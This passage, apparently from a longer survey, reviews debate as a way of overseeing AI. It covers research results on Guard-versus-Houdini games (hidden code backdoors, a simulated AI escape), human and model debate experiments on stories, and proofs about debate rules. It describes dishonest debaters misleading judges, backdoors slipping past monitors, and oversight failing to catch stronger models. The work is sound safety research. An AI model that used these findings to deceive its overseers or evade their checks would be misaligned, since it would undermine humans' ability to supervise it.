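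Independent errors are fairly easy to correct. If the small questions have yes-or-no answers, one could put each question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. The error rate per question would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 81 answers would be right 98% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that all three make.

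Debate has the same problem even though its judge rules on only one of the 81 questions, because a dishonest debater can choose where to attack. If the judge would get a random 1% of questions wrong, there is a 56% chance that the tree contains at least one such question, and the debater only needs to find one.

### Four games against a stronger opponent

Errors also compound when models supervise each other in a chain. People might trust one model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate these chances from games between language models, in which a "Guard" supervises and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. The last column of the table gives the estimated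 success rate when the strongest Houdini is 400 rating points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard does | What the Houdini does | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which side is right | Argues before the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Plays the five villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate | Plays the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden behavior in a program | Adds a flaw that passes the usual tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input | 10.0% |
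| Wargames | Tries to contain a fictional company's AI for five simulated months | Plays the AI and tries to escape | 9.4% |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Engels and colleagues played the models against each other and gave every model one rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's expected chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and 1 chance in 11 when Houdini is rated 400 points higher. To compare games, Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. In their model, skill at a game stays flat for systems too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once better play is impossible.

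The lines had very different slopes. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at beating the judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdinis much more than Guards, mainly because stronger Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker ones.

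A chain with more steps has smaller gaps to cross but more chances to fail. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the last Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in game rating. The formulas of Engels and colleagues then give these results:

| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
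|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps work best here, but the chain still fails more than four times out of five. The success rates for the four games come from the same kind of calculation, using the measured slopes. They fall further when the supervised system is stronger. Each game involved only one level of supervision.

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge who chose between the two sides by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues compare success rates like these with the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. For example, US regulators require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be less than one in ten thousand per year.

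These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Playing the role of an escaping AI is very different from escaping, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the debate game assumed that the debaters wouldn't work together to deceive the judge. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as what models can do. Someone could determine the correct winner of every game, so the games can't test what happens when a model has knowledge that nobody can check.

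### Whether a limited reach would be enough

Many researchers who want more work on debate and amplification doubt that these methods would work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Some recommend aiming them at systems around or somewhat above human level, and think methods that draw on the model's own knowledge are more promising for stronger systems. Others think some form of debate could keep working however powerful AI becomes, but only with substantial new ideas.

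Debate and similar methods might be enough, even if their reach is limited, as long as they work on AI that can do alignment research. People would use them to supervise these systems, and the systems would find a better method for supervising their successors. Christiano and colleagues described this hope in 2021, and researchers have since sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, in which debate is used to supervise an AI doing research inside an AI company. On this view, each method only has to work until the next one is ready, so it doesn't matter that debate eventually fails.

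Critics of this plan object that nobody knows when debate will fail. Developers would keep using it on stronger models, and without an argument for how far it is safe to go, they might discover the limit only after passing it. The latent-knowledge argument strengthens this objection. A human simulator gives reassuring answers on both sides of the limit, so its answers wouldn't show when a model had passed it.

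In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on November 16 (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they rapidly improve.

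Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, is more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by using the height of their hands to show how much they disagreed with each other's claims. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of anything close to them, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

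Irving doesn't have much confidence in current methods either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of them definitely works at scale, and that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. We can therefore learn little from today's experiments about debates between superintelligent systems. Irving expects developers to find, by trial and error, oversight methods that work a fair way past human level, but worries that they will unknowingly pick methods that later fail.

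Irving is also doubtful about leaving the problem to automated researchers. Developers can measure whether a model has become more capable, so they can improve capabilities step by step, with AI doing much of the work. But experiments on current models may provide little evidence about how to align a superintelligence, which makes it hard to tell whether automated alignment research is succeeding. Also, if poor supervision produces a weak model, people will eventually notice and try again, but if it produces a powerful model that takes over, they won't get another chance.

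## Debates about a text the judge cannot read, 2022 to 2024

Several experiments between 2022 and 2024 tested whether debate helps a judge answer questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge had only a few minutes to read it or never saw it. Ought had earlier used a similar setup, in which judges could read only a small part of a review.

### Why researchers used stories

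The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging some 5,000 tokens. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, largely from the 1950s to the 1970s. The question writers read the whole text before writing their questions. Three or five other people answered each question without a time limit, and another five had 45 seconds to skim the text and choose an answer. Half of the questions went into a hard set because most of the hurried readers got them wrong. The majority vote of three new readers was still right on 89% of these.

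Each question has four answers, and the debate experiments keep two of them, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little more than guess between them, just as a person may be unable to tell which of two answers from a more capable AI is right. Because the stories are fiction, it is also hard for judges to rely on what they already know.

But the judge could close this information gap by reading for half an hour, and would find nothing in the story too difficult to follow. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In these debates it is knowledge of a text, while in other tasks it might be skill at reasoning. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected that the test questions had clearly right or wrong answers, unlike many questions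 that call for nuance.

Debaters can also quote sentences from a story. Software can check that a quotation matches the text, so the judge can accept it as evidence without trusting the debater. A model that has learned a subtle pattern from thousands of examples may have no comparable evidence to offer.

### Short debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest form of debate, in which each side makes one argument and nobody replies. They hired 14 freelance writers to defend right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers who could look at the whole story but had 90 seconds per question. In some rounds they saw only the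 story, in others they also saw the excerpts for both answers, and in others they saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

Excerpts improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68% of these right with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 72% with excerpts and arguments. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled.

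The two arguments in each pair were also written independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had carried off some humans. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that damaged passengers would displease its masters, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

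This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only for judges who were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, and the arguments again made almost no difference. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

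Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing doesn't seem to be the explanation. It is more likely that the judges didn't need the arguments, because they already had the best excerpts from both sides and could click on an excerpt to see it in the story. The two studies therefore tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence that the judge can check in context, which is a demanding test.

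### Experienced debaters and patient judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story at all. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning.

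Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and could comment or ask questions. The judge decided when to stop. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice as much space, so the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

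Judges earned points according to

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who continued twice and ended up 90% sure of the correct answer would score −0.25. If that judge was 90% sure of the wrong answer, the score would be −3.42. Saying "fifty-fifty" immediately would score −1. The formula therefore rewards judges for honest probabilities and discourages them from continuing until they have seen the whole story.

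Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by answering "fifty-fifty" at the start.

Judges were also better calibrated in debates. The gap between their confidence and how often they were right averaged 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. However, judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right only 88% of the time, which is a problem if developers want to rely on confident verdicts without checking them.

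Judges also went wrong for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 46% were ones where the honest debater had missed helpful evidence in the story, and in a third the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing sides. Michael and colleagues expected better debaters and better-trained judges to avoid many of these mistakes. But better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers, and the participants may never have found the most effective ways to lie.

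The statistical evidence for debate's advantage is not very strong. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, and slightly more often after adjusting for which judges took part. The team also added consultancy several months into the project, so its sessions had a different mix of participants, who by then had more practice at debating.

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why their results differed from those of 2022. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, their judges could ask questions, and nobody could skim the story for the answer. Another reason is that the two studies compared debate with different things. The judges without arguments in 2022 had excerpts chosen by both sides, while the judge in a consultancy sees only what one side chooses to show. Both results could be right if debate is better than listening to one possibly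 dishonest adviser but no better than reading good excerpts from both sides.

### Debates between language models

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, with people still judging. Judges were right after 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the correct one. With dishonest human consultants, judges were right only 60% of the time. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and more than a third of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted.

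Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They used best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument for every turn and a model without access to the story chose the one most likely to convince the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit in each round of 150 words per debater and 300 for a consultant. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

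Twenty-one human judges, who had all passed a training and test phase, made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test. Khan and colleagues also had language models judge the same questions. The table compares these results with those of Michael and colleagues. The AI judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
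| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. The figure for people without help came from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable. Human judges who could question the debaters were as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript.

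Human judges were more likely to be right when they were confident. On ordinary debate transcripts, they were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. AI judges tended to be overconfident. They also preferred longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Some favored an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments and had AI judges assess each debate twice, with the answers in a different order.

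### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Training models to win debates will make them more persuasive, which could lead judges toward the truth or away from it. To find out which, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 AI debaters. The debaters were versions of four language models, and the versions differed in how many drafts they could choose from and whether they could revise their arguments after criticism. Each debater argued for both right and wrong answers and received a separate Elo rating for each role.

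Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The advantage determines how often the judge will be right when a model debates a copy of itself. By the Elo formula, a model whose rating is 100 points higher when it defends the correct answer should win from that side 64% of the time, and a model with a 200-point advantage should win 76%. In debates between copies on a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the model was more persuasive overall.

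In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because choosing among more drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suspected that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

This matters for training because developers can see who wins a debate even when they don't know the right answer. If debaters who are right tend to win, rewarding debaters for winning should push them toward the truth. By contrast, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had found that rewarding a single model for human approval made its wrong answers more convincing, much as in consultancy.

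However, these debaters weren't trained to win. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts optimizes a model's arguments much less than long training does, and might not reveal the most effective ways to deceive a judge. Other researchers soon trained debaters on the same stories. Khan and colleagues' models had also been trained to be honest, and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The team reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but didn't know whether their results would hold for deceptive models.

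Results with human judges gave this some support, since the judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But their accuracy was very similar with either of these two, even though AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive, so people and AI judges are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, which may be better both at finding the decisive quotation and at explaining it away.

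### Quotations and opponents

Consultants could quote the story too, so access to quotations can't by itself explain why debate did better. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants' quotations revealed 5.8% of the story on average, more than the 3.5% revealed by the two debaters together.

Still, the judges relied heavily on quotations. Khan and colleagues tried giving AI judges only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because lying is easier when debaters don't have to quote anything. Adding arguments to the quotations made these AI judges less accurate, which fits the 2022 results. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges were wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

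This suggests that an opponent helps mainly by finding quotations that the other side would rather hide. In a consultancy, a judge who sees no evidence against the adviser's answer can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is concealing it. In a debate, the judge has more reason to think there is none, because a capable opponent would have quoted any such evidence.

If so, two advisers who each defend one answer and never reply to each other should be nearly as good as a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison, with the following accuracies:

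| What the judge sees | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were 9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, on both easier and harder questions. On the easier questions, nearly all of this gain came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, hearing both sides accounted for 5.3 points and debate added another 3.7. Judges were no more accurate after two turns of debate than after one. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study likewise did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges got worse as the debate went on.

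These experiments therefore provide good evidence that judges benefit when two sides compete to select the evidence, but little evidence that a long exchange brings judges closer to the truth. The 2018 proposal relies on such exchanges to narrow the dispute to one small claim, whereas in the story debates the judge weighed the whole transcript. Replies may still have mattered indirectly, by discouraging debaters from making claims the other side could easily refute.

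Quotations cannot always show a judge which answer is correct, even when all the evidence is in one text. In 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. Ought's participants had the same difficulty with film reviews whose meaning was spread over many remarks. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They had also tried debates in which no text was hidden from the judge, and found a benefit on almost none of the tasks they tested.

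## Debate rules with proofs of honesty, 2023 to 2026

Nothing guaranteed that the honest side would win the story debates. Theorists have meanwhile looked for rules under which honesty is provably the best strategy. The 2018 proof gave such rules, but an honest debater may need unlimited computing power to win under them, as in the count of primes, while a liar can make up numbers with little computation. The liar might therefore have the advantage in debates between real models.

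### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a more realistic model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. An honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, without doing much more work than it takes to answer the question, even though the dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power. The judge must be able to decide with far less work than the honest debater does.

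Many questions also depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a program. The model therefore includes a human-judgment oracle, which the computation queries to settle points such as whether a study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks real people, so only the judge's queries take human time.

The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through them all, which takes him about as long as it took her. Obfuscated arguments fail here because Alice has to write out her whole argument.

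### The protocol step by step

Real people disagree with each other, so the outcome of a step may be partly random. The full protocol keeps Alice from choosing the random events to suit herself, as she could in the 2018 weather example. It goes through the computation in order, and each step comes out as yes or no:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step will be a yes, given the steps so far.
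2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes the probability that Alice has just stated.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to people many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close to her probability, and Bob wins if it isn't.
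6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

Suppose Alice says 75% and the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the answer for that step is yes. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control it alone. Alice can then cheat only by misstating a probability, which Bob can compare with his own estimate.

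Brown-Cohen and his coauthors give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. Alice carries out the plan and leaves out one study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes this, and human raters look at that study without having to check the rest of the review. If about three quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins.

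### Why the judge's work need not grow

Alice's probabilities can't be exact, and the judge can only estimate the true ones from a sample. The theorem therefore requires that small errors in the verdicts don't add up to a very different answer. This is known as a Lipschitz condition, and it says that for some constant K,

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any verdict.

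Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions and answers yes only if every verdict is yes. If each verdict is certain to be yes, so is the answer. If each is only 99.9% likely to be yes, the chance that all 1,000 are is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Lowering each verdict's chance by 0.1 percentage points lowers the answer's chance by about 63, so K must be above 600. K is only about 1 for a computation that picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and returns the verdict.

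When K is larger, the judge has to check a disputed probability more precisely, which takes a number of human verdicts proportional to K². For a given K, the number of verdicts doesn't depend on the length of the computation, because Bob picks out the single step to check. But K can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

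The fixed number of verdicts can also be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million human verdicts on the disputed question even at K = 1. The constants in proofs like this aren't chosen to be small, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer verdicts, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

The main theorems are as follows, leaving out constant factors.

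| People's verdicts | Can debaters question copies? | Honest debaters' time | Verdicts the judge needs | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | T log T | A fixed number | The computation uses little memory, because the judge must read snapshots of it |
| Always the same | Yes | T log T | A fixed number | None |
| Vary at random | Yes | K²T log T | K² | The Lipschitz condition with constant K |

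In the first two cases the honest side always wins. In the third it wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can bring that rate as close to 100% as desired. The team also wrote a computer-checked proof of the third theorem, with slightly different rules, mainly to learn the proof language Lean.

The two theorems that allow questioning of copies also cover cases where Alice must find a solution herself, provided that a person could have verified it by working through a long written argument. This condition is the protocol's main limitation, and Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions not to meet it. For example, if Alice writes a large program, she has to document every part thoroughly enough to answer in advance any objection Bob could raise. The debaters must also predict human verdicts very accurately, and the theorems offer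 no protection against mistakes that most people share.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge also spends time reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then its output and two inputs, which are one bit each. This gives the theorem that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge would read 43 bits of a transcript a trillion bits long.

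There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads only a few bits can reach only a limited number of places in the question and transcript, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. Choosing at random what to read, and accepting some errors, lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

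The main theorem is that a judge can settle a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n if and only if the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each question length n. So whenever a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, a suitably designed debate can settle it with the judge reading very little.

However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and their model contains no human judgment. They don't settle whether so little reading is enough when debaters have limited computing power or when some steps depend on human values. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard each one is to judge, since a person may need hours to answer a single yes-or-no question.

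### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025 by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removes the need to write everything out. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, and the debate follows only one branch. Following only one branch would normally bring back obfuscated arguments, but the new rules don't require Bob to find the false subclaim.

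Alice is the prover and makes the subclaims. Bob is the estimator and only states how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and so on, until a human judge checks the last one. In each round Alice earns

w × s × (v − p).

Here p is the probability Bob assigned to the current claim, and s is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The value v is 1 if the claim counts as true and 0 if it counts as false. In the last round, the human verdict sets v. In earlier rounds, a random draw based on Bob's own estimates decides which subclaims count as true, and these determine v. Alice can therefore gain if Bob's estimates are inconsistent with each other. The weight w grows each round.

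Before the first round, Bob also states the probability that the answer to the original question is yes. Alice gets an opening reward if a random yes-or-no draw with that probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

### A worked example with three claims

Suppose a program works only if all three of its parts work. Both debaters know from a test that exactly one part is faulty, but neither has any idea which. Alice still claims that the program works, and an expert has time to inspect only one part.

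Under the earlier rules, Bob would have to pick which part to inspect. He would pick a sound one two times out of three, and Alice would win.

Under the new rules, Bob says that the program has no chance of working and that each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. Each part then has a 2/3 chance of being sound, and these estimates fit together because no draw from them makes all three parts sound. Alice can only bet against one of the 2/3s. If she calls it too low, she gains 1/3 when the part turns out to be sound and loses 2/3 when it turns out to be faulty. On average she gets

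(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

Alice also earns zero on average if she calls it too high. She can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the fault is. In this example, the opening reward has a weight of 1/9, the check on whether Bob's estimates fit together has a weight of 1/3, and the inspection has a weight of 1. The table shows what Alice earns in several cases.

| Program | Alice says it | Bob's probability for the program, then for each part | Opening | Fit | Inspection | Total |
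|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden fault | works | 0, then 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
| One hidden fault | fails | 0, then 2/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 on average | 1/9 |
| Sound | works | 1, then 1 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Sound | works | 0, then 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sound | works | 0, then 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the program is faulty, Alice earns 1/9 for admitting the fault and nothing for hiding it. If the program is sound, Bob loses 1/9 by being honest and 1/3 by pretending that it fails, whether he keeps pretending until the inspection or stops earlier. The weights have to grow because if they were all 1, Bob would lose 1 by being honest but only 1/3 by giving the program no chance of being sound and spreading the doubt over its parts.

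### The stability condition that remains

When Bob lied about the sound program, he was off by only 1/3 on each part, but this turned a certain yes into a certain no. The weights must account for how sensitive an argument is to such errors. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the main claim is answered wrongly with probability at most ρε.

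For three parts that must all work, ρ is 3, and for 100 steps that must all be right, it is 100. Arguments with independent support are more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the majority decides. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

The main theorem of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* covers debates with d levels of splitting and has two halves:

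- If Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and her way of splitting is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can limit her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹. A small error term remains, which Bob can shrink with more computation.

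In the program example, if Alice answered only 70% of questions correctly, Bob could limit her to about 0.7/9, when she could have earned 1/9. A second theorem covers training in which Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. At an equilibrium of this game, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

The proof of the second half uses a procedure that corrects Bob's estimates whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors, until she can find no more. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

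Some of the requirements are also very demanding. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2³ʳ, where r is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for 20. The equilibrium theorem requires that Alice's splitting be stable and that her answers to all subclaims be correct, each on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and ten levels, each condition may fail on only about one question in 400 million. Developers might also have to run about a million such debates before they got a useful training signal.

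Alice needs stability only when she is honest. Without it, Bob can defeat true claims as well as false ones. The rules are therefore better at rejecting false mathematical claims than at confirming true ones, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Debaters could instead supply computer-checked proofs for mathematics and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

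The 2025 version defined the stability condition in terms of each subclaim's probability given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's probability on its own.

### Random checks and the best possible rules

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on simpler rules for the same kinds of arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument depends too much on a few of them, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving the more important ones a higher chance, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judge checks the last subclaim.

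Suppose a modeling assumption is accepted if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If most of them actually don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a 26% chance of picking one of these at random. If she says that only 50 support it, Bob wins by pointing out that a single error would overturn her conclusion.

The measure of how sensitive an argument is, called fractional block sensitivity, turns out to be the same as ρ. The protocol sets a limit on ρ at each split, and Li and colleagues prove the following:

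- An honest Alice always wins if she can find a way of splitting that stays within the limit and can answer every subclaim correctly.
- If her answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does.

The faulty program has a ρ of 3 and one level, so Bob catches Alice at least a third of the time. If they play ten times and one loss is enough to reject her claim, he succeeds 98% of the time.

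These guarantees hold for every question, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier and more stable. But the number of repetitions still grows as ρᵈ. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, that is about a million repetitions, compared with about 10²⁰ verdicts to check the whole tree at 99 papers per level.

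A third theorem shows that no other rules can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of human verdicts that Bob and the judge together need to tell a true claim from a false one grows at least as fast as ρᵈ. For an argument with 100 essential steps, they need at least 80 verdicts to be right 90% of the time. This confirms what Barnes and Christiano found when they considered checking such arguments at random.

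The theorem assumes that the small questions at the end are all different and that human judgment is a black box, which one can learn about only by asking. Better rules would have to use something else, such as known structure in people's judgments or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Whether two debaters are necessary

A single untrusted AI can prove to a weak judge that its answer to an ordinary computation is correct. The standard method translates the computation into algebra, which requires knowing the computation's code. Nobody has the code for human judgment, so theorists turned to two competing debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold.

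They show that a single AI is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human verdicts change. The judge can then check a random sample of verdicts, which can be smaller if the computation tolerates more errors. Their other protocol doesn't require robustness, but it works only if the black box follows a simple algebraic formula, which is easier to arrange for a database than for a person.

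Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI method works for every computation that uses a black box. If the result depends on every verdict, the judge has to check them all. The method therefore excludes much the same delicate arguments as the recent debate protocols. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity.

### What must hold besides the theorem

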